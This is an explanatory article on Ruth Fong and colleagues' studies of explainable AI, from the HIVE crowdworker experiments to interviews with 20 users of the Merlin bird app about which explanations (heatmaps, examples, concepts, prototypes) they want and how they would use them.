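# Ruth Fong and colleagues' studies of what users of the Merlin bird app want from AI explanations

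## From laboratory tests to interviews with app users, 2021 to 2022

Explainable AI (XAI) methods are meant to make an AI system's workings or outputs understandable to people. Researchers publish hundreds of papers a year on these methods, and have built them mostly for developers who want to inspect their own systems. In the summer of 2022, a team at Princeton University instead interviewed 20 end-users of Merlin, a free phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The team asked them what they would want explained and what they would do with an explanation.

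Ruth Fong, Sunnie S. Y. Kim, Andrés Monroy-Hernández, Olga Russakovsky and Elizabeth Anne Watkins published two papers based on the interviews. *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) is about explanations and appeared at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) is about trust and appeared at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Kim is the first author of both papers, and Fong is the fourth.

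Fong finished a doctorate in engineering science at Oxford in 2020 and joined Princeton's teaching faculty in 2021, according to Princeton University's page *Ruth Fong*. Fong's earlier work was on heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that a model relied on, and it did not involve users. A large experiment in which the explanations performed poorly then led to a set of hour-long interviews with birders.

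### What there is to explain

An image classifier takes in a photo as a grid of pixel color values. It passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, whose settings, often millions of them, come from training on labeled photos. This produces a score for each species, and the classifier's answer is the species with the highest score. The model doesn't have to represent a beak or a wing bar in a form that a person could read. A user who sees "House Wren, 0.9" gets no explanation of why the model chose that species.

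XAI methods for images explain a model's output in four main ways. Suppose a model has labeled a photo Northern Cardinal. A heatmap explanation is a colored overlay marking the image regions that mattered most to the output, which might include the crest but not the branch. An example explanation is a set of training photos that the model treats as most similar to the user's photo, in this case photos of other cardinals. A concept explanation is a list of named features, each with a number for how much it counted for or against the output, such as "crest, +1.2" and "long beak, −0.6". A prototype explanation puts boxes on parts of the user's photo, such as the crest, and matches each to a similar-looking part of a training photo, such as another cardinal's crest. Concept and prototype explanations are both part-based, because they break the output into parts or features.

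Explanation methods also differ in when they produce the explanation. A post-hoc method works out what drove the output of an already trained model. An interpretable-by-design model produces the explanation as part of computing its answer. For example, it might first score the crest, the beak and the wings, then add up those scores to choose a species. This distinction is separate from the four forms of explanation, since heatmaps and concept-based explanations can each be post-hoc or by design.

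Fong's early work was of the post-hoc kind. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, found the important region by blurring parts of the image and watching the score. In its basic form their method looks for the mask

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

where $x_0$ is the photo and $m$ gives each pixel a value between 0 (blur it away) and 1 (leave it alone). $\Phi(x_0; m)$ is the photo after blurring, and $f_c$ is the model's score for the class in question, say robin. The first term is a charge for every pixel blurred, with $\lambda$ setting the price, and the second is a charge for whatever robin score survives. The best mask is therefore the smallest blur that stops the model from recognizing a robin, and that blur is the heatmap.

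One advantage of this approach is that anyone can check it. On a photo of a truck, a competing method highlighted the back bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred the bumper, the model's truck score rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper can hardly have been the reason for the answer. This tests faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. The test involves no people, and a perfectly faithful heatmap might still be useless to the person looking at it.

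### HIVE: do explanations help people catch errors?

*HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), a 2021 paper by Kim, Nicole Meister, Vikram Ramaswamy, Fong and Russakovsky, tested the usefulness of explanations directly. It was presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022. The study compared four methods. Grad-CAM draws a post-hoc heatmap. BagNet produces a heatmap by design, because it adds up evidence from small patches of the image and predicts the class with the largest total. ProtoPNet compares the photo with ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species and adds up the weighted similarities. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, where each fork depends on whether a certain part is present in the photo.

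The participants were 950 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in 19 studies of 50 people each. Most had little background in machine learning. In the agreement task they saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task they saw four possible classes for the same photo, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought correct. The team hid the species names, so that nobody could fall back on knowing what a cardinal looks like. The results for bird photos were:

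| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Right class picked when the model was right | Right class picked when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

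Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns of figures and 25% in the last two. People believed more than half of the wrong predictions under every method. When the model was wrong and they had to find the right class among four, they did about as well as chance with Grad-CAM and a little better with BagNet. The same test on everyday objects gave 26% to 30%. The finding about chance-level performance on wrong predictions applies only to the two heatmap methods, because the other methods were not tested on this, which summaries of HIVE tend to leave out.

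Kim and colleagues interpret the agreement results as confirmation bias, in which an explanation makes people inclined to accept whatever it explains. That may well be true, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. No group saw predictions without explanations (with the species names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging them), so some of the belief could come from a tendency to say yes. The safer conclusion is that the explanations failed to warn people about wrong predictions, which is still a problem for a tool that is supposed to reveal errors.

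Another problem with the prototype methods was that the patches they matched often did not look alike to people, though the methods' appeal depends on that resemblance. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and participants' ratings was 0.06, close to zero, and for ProtoPNet the team found no significant relationship either. Participants scored 86.5% on a simple practice tree, so confusion about decision trees doesn't explain ProtoTree's poor results.

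People still liked having explanations. On average, participants said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) made the sharpest criticism of HIVE in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They objected to its fine-grained rating scales, since people may not agree on what each step means, and to its rectangular boxes, which can cover much more of the bird than the model responded to. They also noted that HIVE covered only two prototype methods on one dataset and relied on the untested assumption that each prototype makes sense by itself. Their most serious complaint was that HIVE did not show people the model's real procedure, because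 it sorted the prototypes by class and hid the scores that the model adds up.

Davoodi and colleagues then ran their own experiments with six prototype methods and three sets of images, replacing the ratings with simple choices and the boxes with outlines. People judged between 32% and 43% of the matches to be alike, depending on the method, which Davoodi and colleagues noted agreed with HIVE's findings. The results for the decision process were very different from HIVE's. When people could see the scores and a code number for each class, they correctly guessed ProtoPNet's output 96% of the time, and did nearly as well with three of the other four methods in that test.

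This critique undercuts any claim that people can't follow how ProtoPNet reaches its answer, at least for photos where ten prototypes determine the answer (Davoodi and colleagues left out the rest). But predicting a model's answer is a different skill from noticing that the answer is wrong. Someone who can add up the scores for class 17 may predict the answer every time without learning whether it is right. The critique also doesn't address HIVE's heatmap results, which are the source of the chance-level figure. A separate user study is consistent with HIVE's prototype results. In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people with ProtoPNet explanations scored 51.5%, not significantly better than guessing, compared with 62.1% for a newer method.

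HIVE itself acknowledges a different weakness, which is that Mechanical Turk workers have no stake in identifying the birds correctly. It says the ideal evaluation would take place in context, with domain experts or the end-users of a real application, and gives the example of bird experts choosing among explanations for a bird recognition model.

### Fong's account of the change of direction

Fong described this sequence in a talk in Tübingen in March 2023, some months after the interviews. The slides (Fong 2023, *Directions in Interpretability*) divide the field's first decade into three lines of work: pictures of what a network's internal units respond to (2013 to 2018), heatmaps (2013 to 2019), and models designed to be interpretable (from 2020). According to Fong, nearly all of this work aimed to understand or approximate one type of image network. Fong proposed that researchers spend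 the next decade working on other types of model and putting people at the center of how explanation methods are designed, evaluated and released.

The talk listed several shifts and paired each with a paper. It paired HIVE with the move from automated to human-centered evaluation, and the Merlin study with the move from interpretability by machine-learning researchers to "user-oriented interpretability". One slide contrasted the Merlin study with earlier work, which had relied on automated measures or short experiments and had involved either no people or Mechanical Turk workers "considering hypothetical AI use". That description also fits HIVE, so Fong was in effect presenting the interviews as an answer to the limits of the group's own previous paper. She also had a more general motive. She told Aldoubosh on the student podcast *Brains, Black Holes, and Beyond* that the job was to explain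 models to the people who will use them and whom they will affect, since nobody should have to take a developer's word that a model is good enough.

### Why Merlin

The team wanted an AI product that people used in everyday life, that had users ranging from novices to experts in both the subject and AI, and that belonged to a field where XAI researchers had already done a good deal of work. Merlin met all three conditions. It had over a million downloads, and most other birding apps were digital field guides without AI. According to the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *The Story*, Merlin dates from 2014, Photo ID from November 2017 and Sound ID from June 2021. Both features use computer vision. Sound ID turns a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and analyzes the picture.

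Researchers first tested many explanation methods for images on Caltech-UCSD Birds, the photo collection from which HIVE took its 200 species. Two of the researchers behind that collection, Pietro Perona and Serge Belongie, led the university groups that helped Cornell build Photo ID. So the methods that the team wanted to show Merlin's users had already worked on very similar material, and the users' comments would directly interest the people developing those methods.

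Merlin is also better at identifying birds than most of its users, so they can't easily spot its mistakes, unlike the owner of a phone who sees at once when face recognition gets it wrong. For the FAccT paper, it also mattered that users have at least something to lose from a wrong identification, because the question of trust doesn't arise without some risk.

### Recruitment and interviews

Kim and colleagues posted a screening survey on a birding Discord server, on a Slack group for AI in conservation, on several Slack workspaces at their own university and on Twitter, where they also wrote directly to accounts that had mentioned Merlin. From the replies they chose people so as to spread the sample over three levels of domain knowledge (here, knowledge of birds) and three levels of AI knowledge. The number of participants in each combination was:

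| | Low AI knowledge | Medium AI knowledge | High AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low bird knowledge | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium bird knowledge | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| High bird knowledge | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Participants rated "low" on bird knowledge ranged from people who knew nothing about birds to people who had recently taken up birding. Those rated "high" had been birding for more than a few years or worked with birds, for instance as ornithologists. Participants rated "low" on AI knowledge had at most heard of a few AI concepts, and two of them did not know that Merlin used AI. Those rated "high" used, studied or worked with AI day to day. Eleven of the 20 participants opened Merlin several times a week, eight once a week and one once a month.

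The interviews took place over Zoom in July and August 2022 and lasted about an hour each. Participants received 30 dollars, as a gift card or a donation to bird conservation. The interviewer first asked how, where and why they used Merlin, and what was at stake when they did. Open questions and a survey then covered what they wanted to know about the AI. Finally, the interviewer showed them mock-ups of the four kinds of explanation for three real Merlin identifications. The interviews also included questions about trust, which the team coded separately for the FAccT paper.

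The survey adapted the XAI Question Bank, a list of questions a user might ask about an AI system. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) had sorted these questions into nine categories in *Questioning the AI*. Four concern the system as a whole: its training data, output, performance and general workings. The other five concern a particular answer, and for a bird photo they would be roughly as follows. Why is this a House Wren? Why is it not a Marsh Wren? What would the app answer if the photo were different? What would have to change for the answer to become Marsh Wren? How much could the photo change and still get the answer House Wren? Kim and colleagues added a tenth category, on transparency. Participants marked each question as one they could already answer, one they were curious about, or both.

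Liao and colleagues built the Question Bank by working back from existing explanation methods to the questions those methods could answer. They then extended the list through interviews with 20 designers at IBM, who drew on their experience of users' needs, but end-users did not take part directly. A survey built this way could easily miss something that users want and no algorithm provides, so the open questions in the Merlin interviews were important for finding such needs. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the bank with actual users, including the Merlin study.

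To analyze the interviews, two authors read five transcripts and drafted a codebook, a list of labels for what participants said, such as "desire to know the AI's confidence in its output". All five authors then revised it over several meetings, moving from descriptions of individual remarks to broader themes and removing those that overlapped. One author used the final version to recode all 20 transcripts.

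The team chose not to calculate inter-rater reliability, a statistic for how often two people who code the same text independently give it the same labels. They argued that their codebook was a shared interpretation reached by discussion, so comparing individual coders afterward would add little rigor. They cited McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, who had found in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* that only about one in nine qualitative papers in the field included the statistic, so leaving it out was normal. However, the CHI paper often lists which participants held a view, and because one person did the final coding, readers can't know how closely another coder's lists would have matched. The lists seem best treated as a rough guide to how common a view was.

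### The limits of the sample

Twenty participants is a reasonable number for long interviews but very small for comparing groups. Each combination of bird and AI knowledge had one to three people, with only one person in the group with medium bird knowledge and high AI knowledge. Kim and colleagues acknowledged this and said they wanted more people in the smaller groups. A later study of explanations for bird images, *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), used only two levels for each dimension and recruited six people for each of its four groups.

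All 20 were also active users, so the sample left out people who had tried Merlin, found it unreliable and deleted it. This probably affects the findings on trust more than those on explanations. The recruitment channels favored people who talk about birds or AI online, and 13 of the 20 had at least a basic grasp of AI, surely a higher share than among the million or so people who had downloaded the app.

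The last limit was that the Princeton team had no connection with Merlin's developers and no access to its models. They couldn't ask the developers what they would want from explanations. They also couldn't generate real explanations of what Merlin did, so they drew mock-ups and told participants that they were mock-ups. The interviews could therefore show how people react to a form of explanation and what they think they would do with it, but not whether they would react the same way to explanations computed from Merlin's own model.

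## What Merlin users wanted to know and what they would do with explanations

### Curiosity and effort

In the survey, Merlin's users seemed curious about almost everything to do with its AI. Kim and colleagues wrote that participants wanted to know everything about it. A doctoral dissertation, Kim (2025), *Advancing Responsible AI with Human-Centered Evaluation*, gives the counts for the 19 participants who filled in the survey. No question had more than four people who neither knew the answer nor cared to. Some of the counts were:

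| Question about the app | Could already answer | Curious | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collected the data? | 5 | 17 | 0 |
| What is the size of the data? | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| What features does the app consider? | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| In what situations is it likely to be wrong? | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| Why did it predict this species? | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Why this species instead of that one? | 8 | 7 | 4 |

(People could tick both of the first two columns, so some rows add up to more than 19.)

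The CHI paper's summary counts people who already had a good idea of the answer together with people who wanted one, which obscures how many were curious. Participants were most curious about the training data, and as Kim points out, the developers could address that with better documentation. Only seven were curious about why the app had predicted a particular species, the question most explanation methods for images try to answer. Yet 15 wanted to know what features the app considers, which is nearly the same question. Perhaps participants thought the "why" question had an obvious answer, that the bird looks like a House Wren, but we can't tell from the survey.

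The interviewer then asked how far participants would go to get their answers. Many would not go very far, and the paper lists ten who felt this way, including one who "wouldn't go tremendously out of my way". Some of them would read documentation if it was easy to find, or listen to a podcast. One beginner with little knowledge of AI preferred not to know how the app worked: "No, I don't want to ruin the mystique."

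Three people who work with AI were willing to do more. Two would contact the developers, and the third wanted to get some data and experiment with it. The paper adds three keen birders, who were curious about hard cases such as mockingbirds, which imitate other species. The pattern isn't strict, though, since two of the five participants with high AI knowledge and one of the keen birders are among the ten who wouldn't go out of their way.

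### What users asked for before they saw any explanation

When discussing their own use of Merlin, participants asked for more practical information. Six wanted a general understanding of what the AI can and cannot do. One of them said this would help them tell when an identification was less reliable and choose better photos to give the app.

Eight participants wanted to see how confident the AI was. One asked for a percentage, because without it "I just don't have a gauge of how correct it is". A ninth suggested that when the app couldn't identify the species, it should say so and give a broader answer, such as that the bird was some kind of wren.

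Four users wanted more detailed outputs. One wanted Sound ID to highlight the part of a recording where it detected each species, since it is hard to tell which bird is making which sound when several sing at once. The other three wanted the app to name the type of sound, such as a song or an alarm call. Each species makes many sounds, so checking an identification by ear takes a lot of work.

Kim and colleagues note that participants said all this before seeing the mock-ups, so the mock-ups can't have given them these ideas. But earlier questions might have prompted them to think about confidence and limitations. According to the interview script in Kim's dissertation, the interviewer had already asked how accurate Merlin was, how people knew whether it was right, and whether it worked better on certain inputs or species.

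### Four uses for explanations

The interviewer's script included the question "How would you use this explanation?" for each kind of mock-up. Participants described four uses beyond understanding the output.

Seven people would use explanations to decide when to trust an identification. One would feel more confident if a heatmap showed the AI "looking at the right things", and more skeptical if it highlighted something irrelevant. Another would doubt the answer if a concept explanation listed a long beak on a bird that didn't have one.

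Fourteen participants wanted to learn to identify birds on their own. They would note which features the AI relied on and look for them the next time they went birding. One pointed out that birders usually learn this from mentors, that not everyone has the connections to meet one, and that an app could make the same knowledge available to anyone. Participants realized that the AI might use different features than an expert would, but this didn't worry them much, and one hoped the AI would draw attention to features that people had overlooked. Kim and colleagues suspect that people want to learn from Merlin because of its expertise, and that they may not want lessons from other kinds of AI.

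Four participants wanted to give the AI better photos or recordings. One hoped to learn how to change a photo to make it easier for the AI to interpret. Another criticized heatmap and example explanations for not helping with this, asking, "Does it make you take a different photo?" Some participants already tried to improve their photos or recordings. One chose photos showing the bird from the side and raised the brightness or contrast before uploading them, and another pointed the microphone closer to the bird.

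Three participants, all with high AI knowledge, wanted to give feedback to the developers. One imagined tapping a box that the AI had drawn around part of a tree and marking it "not a part of the bird", which would give the developers a corrected label. Another wanted to tell the app which of its example photos looked most like the bird. The third thought explanations would make people better at identifying birds, so they would contribute more accurate data and improve Merlin.

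### Usability and collaboration

Kim and colleagues describe these efforts to help the AI as collaboration, which they distinguish from usability. Information improves usability if it helps people make better or faster decisions based on the AI's output. For example, a confidence score for a blurry photo of a wren helps the user decide whether to believe the answer. Information improves collaboration if it helps people make the output more accurate, as advice to photograph the bird from the side does.

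Kim and colleagues argue that explanations should help people work with AI, much as VizWiz helped blind users work with remote workers. In VizWiz, which Bigham and colleagues described in 2010, users took a photo and sent the workers a question about it, such as where the tomato soup was. The photos were often blurred, tilted or badly lit, so the developers added software that prompted users about lighting, centering and distance. The photos improved, and the workers could answer more of the questions well.

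The comparison supports giving people advice about their photos more strongly than it supports giving them explanations, because the VizWiz prompts were about the photo, not how anyone had reached an answer. An app could tell a birder that a picture is too dark without explaining anything about its model.

There is also a question of whether users or the app should do the work of dealing with poor photos. In *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of AI-generated product descriptions, blind and low-vision participants wanted better guidance on retaking photos. But some worried that people with multiple disabilities would find it harder to follow, and the study recommends improving the technology first so that users don't bear the burden of taking good photos. Birders are under less pressure because many enjoy photography, but it is still fair to ask why the app shouldn't handle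 a dark photo itself.

### How many people wanted to help the AI?

The CHI paper reports that participants "unanimously" wanted practical information that could improve their collaboration with the AI, but the supporting passage names only 15 of the 20 participants. A more serious problem is that most of what those 15 asked for improves usability under the paper's own definition. A confidence score, or a marker showing when a bird sang, helps a person judge an answer but does not make the answer more accurate.

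The claim of unanimity therefore depends on defining collaboration broadly. Kim and colleagues say they hadn't set out to study collaboration and the idea emerged from their analysis. Their theme covers understanding the AI's limits and finding the sources of errors, as well as supplying better inputs. Under the narrower definition, the paper names seven people who wanted to help the AI, four through better inputs and three through feedback. Twice as many wanted to learn to identify birds without its help, so the title *Help Me Help the AI* refers to one of the less common wishes.

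These counts don't measure how common each wish is among Merlin's users. The team picked participants for variety and asked open questions, which bring out only what a person thinks of. Someone who never mentioned feedback might have agreed if the interviewer had suggested it. Even with a random sample and direct questions, four people out of 20 would be compatible with a true share from about 6% to 44%. The lists also contain at least one error. The paper attributes a remark about learning to an experienced birder, but its table classes that person as a beginner.

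Fong summarized the findings in the Tübingen talk with a slide on the "creator-consumer gap". The phrase had already appeared in the title of a 2022 workshop paper by the team, listed on Kim's CV, and the CHI paper credits the idea to Ehsan and colleagues (2021). According to the slide, AI creators want details of the system, and use explanations to understand outputs and decide when to trust them. End-users want practical information, and would also use explanations to learn, help the AI and give feedback.

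The slide reasonably summarizes why methods built for developers may not suit everyone else, but it simplifies the interviews. It labels end-users with low AI knowledge "not curious", when most were curious but unwilling to make much effort. It also lists feedback as a use for end-users in general, although only those with high AI knowledge brought it up. The team had no access to Merlin's developers, so the creators' side of the comparison can't come from them.

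### Do explanations teach people to identify species?

The four uses are intentions that participants described while looking at mock-ups on a video call. Nobody in the study used an explanation to identify a bird or to learn how to identify one. Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Goyal and colleagues and by Pazzani and colleagues in which explanations helped students learn to distinguish birds. Those tasks were fairly easy, with only two species to choose from.

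A larger experiment found no lasting benefit. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, asked 1,200 online workers to identify three easily confused species of wild bee. Each person identified ten photos alone, ten with the AI's help and then ten more alone. Of the six groups of workers, one saw only the AI's prediction, another also saw its confidence, and the other four saw a concept or example explanation as well. Every group did better with the AI's help, but no better alone afterwards than before, and the explanations added no noticeable benefit beyond that of the prediction.

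One Merlin user worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would teach people the wrong thing, and the experiment also supports this concern. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its prediction and confidence agreed with it 52% of the time. Agreement rose to 63% and 69% with the two kinds of example explanation, but was 45% and 48% with the concept explanations.

Ten photos give people little chance to learn, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been tired by the end. A birder who opens Merlin every week and wants to improve has a much better chance of learning. So the result doesn't show that the 14 participants were wrong about themselves, but it makes it hard to assume that people will pick up the skill just by seeing explanations.

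Images seem to teach better when they are made for teaching. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, built a system that changes a picture from one category just enough to put it in another. For example, it turns a Monarch butterfly into a Viceroy by adding a line across the wing, keeping the rest of the picture as similar as possible. The system determines what to change by comparing the average numerical representation of each category's images. People who trained with these altered images became significantly better at telling the categories apart than people who trained with ordinary, unpaired ones.

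The system shows how two categories differ but doesn't explain why a particular model gave a particular answer. Still, it is close to something Merlin's users wanted. In the survey, 12 of the 19 were curious how a photo would have to change to get a different prediction, but none of the four kinds of mock-up showed them an altered photo.

### Do people help the AI when they can?

Kim later co-authored *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), a study in which people could guide an AI as it identified birds. The model divided a photo into a grid of 49 patches and compared them with patches of training photos. Eighteen people with machine-learning expertise made 1,400 decisions about whether the model's original answer was correct. Some saw a fixed explanation, while others could also choose which patches the model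 used and see whether its answer changed.

Letting people guide the model did not significantly change how often they judged its original answer correctly. They were right 73.6% of the time when they could guide the model and 72.7% when they couldn't. When the original answer was wrong, the figures were 59.4% and 60.1%. Guidance could mislead people, because a model that repeated its mistake seemed more believable. When that happened, they were right only 52.6% of the time, close to chance, compared with 65.4% when their guidance led the model to the right answer.

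Nguyen and colleagues suggest that there was little to gain because the birds were already clearly visible in most photos, and the model often made mistakes for other reasons. The experiment is also only an indirect test of what Merlin's users had in mind, because it measured how well people judged the model's first answer and didn't let them take a better photo.

Correcting the model's mistakes looks more promising. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran an experiment with 342 people who had to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model first detected six features, such as a striped chest, and then used them to choose a species. One group could correct the features, after which the model updated its answer. The results were:

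| Help that people received | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| The model's answer | 79% |
| The answer and the detected features | 82% |
| The answer and features they could correct | 83% |

The differences among the three groups with AI help were not statistically significant. People used the corrections sensibly, changing 33% of the features the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. They identified 88% of birds correctly when they changed at least one feature, and 79% when they changed none. But 30 of the 86 people who could correct the model never did, even though the most accurate participants could win a bonus.

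Without those 30, the group's accuracy was 86%, just significantly better than that of people who saw only the model's answer. But the people who made corrections may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because leaving out the people who made no corrections didn't improve the results of a similar experiment on fraudulent emails. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't rule out the problem, because corrections didn't help in the email task anyway. In that experiment, too, about a third of the people who could make corrections never made any.

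In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots, participants often struggled to explain in words what was wrong, and some stopped trying after the chatbot had made a few basic mistakes. They were giving feedback to get a better answer, a more immediate reward than a birder gets for helping developers improve a future version of Merlin.

### What eBird shows its users now

Merlin's Photo ID model now also checks the photos that people upload to eBird, the Cornell Lab's website for recording bird sightings. According to eBird's help page, the model draws a box around every bird it finds, then gives each box a species and a score. Users usually see no message. They see a suggestion only if the model is confident that the species they reported isn't in the photo and that another species, known to occur in that region on that date, is.

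The eight participants wanted to see the model's confidence and judge for themselves. Instead, the model's confidence determines whether a suggestion appears. The model also doesn't offer broader answers such as "some kind of wren", because it suggests only species, though eBird advises users to report a broader group themselves when they are unsure.

eBird is closer to the wishes of the three people who wanted to give feedback. It tells users who still disagree with a suggestion to keep their own identification, add a note explaining why, and contact eBird with the details, which it says helps to improve Merlin. A birder can do this without knowing anything about AI. There is no evidence that the Princeton interviews influenced any of these features.

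## How users judged four kinds of explanation

In the last part of each interview, the interviewer showed three real results from Merlin's Photo ID. Merlin correctly identified the bird in the first photo as an Evening Grosbeak. It mistook a Marsh Wren in the second photo for a House Wren, a mistake that experienced birders also make. For the third photo, it answered Ruby-throated Hummingbird, a mistake that people wouldn't make.

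Kim and colleagues had drawn a heatmap, an example explanation, a concept explanation and a prototype explanation for each result, twelve mock-ups in all. The interviewer introduced the four kinds in random order and explained in a sentence how to read each one. For heatmaps, the interviewer said that the AI treats the red regions as evidence for its answer. Participants said what they liked and disliked about each kind, how it could be better, whether they wanted it in Merlin and how much it helped them understand the AI's reasoning.

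### Heatmaps and examples

Opinions on heatmaps varied the most. One participant found them clear at once ("it hits you right away"), and two liked them because they used heatmaps in their own work. Another said, "I hate those things", and one felt that heatmaps belonged in weather forecasts. Ten participants complained that the heatmaps were too coarse. The red area covered more or less the whole bird, whereas birders look for a few field marks, the small features that separate one species from another. Three said a heatmap didn't show the reason for an answer, and one of them asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?"

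Participants agreed that example explanations were easy to understand. Four would use them to check an answer by comparing their own photo with the examples. But eight found them uninformative, often because a row of similar birds doesn't show which features mattered. Merlin already shows photos of each species it suggests. Participants understood that those photos are the same for everyone, while an example explanation would show the training photos most similar to their own. Four still thought the examples would add little, and two preferred the existing photos because they were better pictures.

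### Concepts and prototypes

Most participants liked concept explanations because birders also identify birds feature by feature. One experienced birder said this was "exactly how you would basically learn to ID a bird" before the technology existed. A list of concepts also lets people check each item against the bird. Three participants liked the total score, which they took as a sign of the AI's confidence.

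Four people found the concepts too general and wanted birders' terms, such as "rump", "wingbar" and "cap", instead of "long beak" and "white body". Seven wanted the numbers to be easier to understand, including one who asked, "Like is 1.7 good?" Four found this kind of explanation itself overwhelming or unattractive.

Kim and colleagues write that people with low AI knowledge found concept explanations overwhelming, while those with high AI knowledge found all four kinds intuitive. Fong drew a similar contrast in the Tübingen talk. The paper's lists of participants only partly support this. Three of the four people who found concept explanations overwhelming had low AI knowledge. But three of the seven who wanted clearer numbers, including the person who asked about 1.7, were among the five participants with high AI knowledge. Hiding the numbers from beginners would not be enough, because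 some experts couldn't interpret them either. The person who called heatmaps "simply not intuitive" had medium AI knowledge, and one of the two who used heatmaps at work had low AI knowledge.

Fourteen of the 20 participants liked prototype explanations best, including six of the seven with low AI knowledge and three of the five with high AI knowledge. Participants tended to prefer prototypes to concept explanations because prototypes are visual and show where each part is. One participant liked that this "skips over the whole language issue".

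Participants had fewer serious complaints about prototypes. Five found the display cluttered or hard to see, and three couldn't always tell what a matched part was supposed to show. Three found some parts uninteresting, especially the feet, since few species differ in their feet. Seven suggested combining prototypes with another kind of explanation, and four of them wanted to add concepts.

### The Marsh Wren, explained four ways

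A Marsh Wren has a white eyebrow and a House Wren doesn't, so a good explanation of Merlin's mistake would draw the user's attention to the eyebrow. One participant worked out the mistake by noticing that the heatmap didn't highlight the areas that distinguish wren species. But this participant was an experienced birder who knew where to look, and a beginner would have seen only that the heatmap colored the wren red.

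An example explanation would show photos of House Wrens, and the user would have to notice that none of them has the white eyebrow. The same experienced birder worried that this would "open the door for user error" when species differ so slightly. A concept explanation could settle the question in one line by listing a white eyebrow as evidence against House Wren, but a term as general as "long beak" would not help. A prototype explanation could help if one of its boxes was on the bird's head and the matching photo showed the plainer face of a House Wren. If the boxes were on the wings and feet, where the two wrens look more alike, the explanation would probably make the wrong answer more convincing.

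All four kinds mainly explain why Merlin chose House Wren, but this user needs to know why it didn't choose Marsh Wren. Fong's slides include another kind, called counterfactual, which is designed for comparisons like this, with the example of why a bird is a Cardinal and not a Summer Tanager. The team didn't include this kind in the interviews.

### A design for Merlin

Based on these reactions, Kim and colleagues proposed a design for Merlin that combines prototypes and concepts. The user would first see their own photo with a few boxes on it. Tapping a box would show the matching part of a training photo and a short description, such as "white stripes across the folded wing". Users and bird experts would help choose a small number of prototypes for each species, leaving out dull or repetitive ones. Users could choose to see the similarity scores and other numbers.

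This design deals with most of the complaints by reducing clutter, explaining what each part shows and making the numbers optional. With experts involved, the developers could also make sure every wren had a prototype for its face.

However, choosing prototypes by hand could make the explanations less faithful. For example, the model might rely on a bird's feet, or on the reeds behind it. If the developers remove those prototypes from the display but not from the model, users will see a more sensible explanation than the true one. They also won't see a box around the reeds, which would have given them good reason to doubt the answer.

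### Participants' doubts about explanations

Two participants who knew about XAI methods asked how faithful the explanations would be. One said example explanations felt like "cheating interpretability" unless the AI really identified birds by grouping similar photos. Both asked whether a concept explanation meant that the AI had recognized the concepts and used them to identify the bird, or whether a separate system had produced a list of concepts afterward. A user can't tell which from the list alone. Kim and colleagues point out that explaining what an explanation shows may be more complicated than the explanation itself.

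Two others worried about convincing explanations of wrong answers. One was concerned about people trying to learn. The other thought users might "double down on the incorrect identification". If the app relied on those users to supply or check its data, their mistakes could make the model worse.

### Four recommendations for XAI research

Kim and colleagues' first recommendation is that researchers design explanations with end-users. The interviews support this well. Participants immediately recognized that "white body" was not a birder's term, suggested better terms and offered to help develop the list.

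The second is that explanations should include why a feature mattered as well as which features did. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a need to explain cause and effect inside the model, which they describe as an open problem. But some of the people who asked "why" may have wanted a simpler answer, about the birds rather than the model. A birder who asks why the face matters might be satisfied to learn that a Marsh Wren has a white eyebrow and a House Wren doesn't.

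They also recommend using more than one form of explanation and type of evidence where this helps. Participants asked why Merlin's photo and sound features worked separately, when birders combine a bird's appearance, song and location. They advise researchers to test explanations rigorously throughout development, for both the method's intended purpose and the ways people will use it, because explanations can mislead people or make them trust AI too much.

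### Do real prototypes look like the mock-ups?

The preference for prototypes needs this kind of testing because participants judged drawings. The researchers could draw matches that made sense, but real prototype methods often can't find such matches. In the HIVE experiments, Kim and colleagues had found little or no relationship between the models' similarity scores and people's own ratings. One Merlin user said they would be more skeptical of an answer if the matched parts didn't look similar. With a real method, this person might doubt many correct answers.

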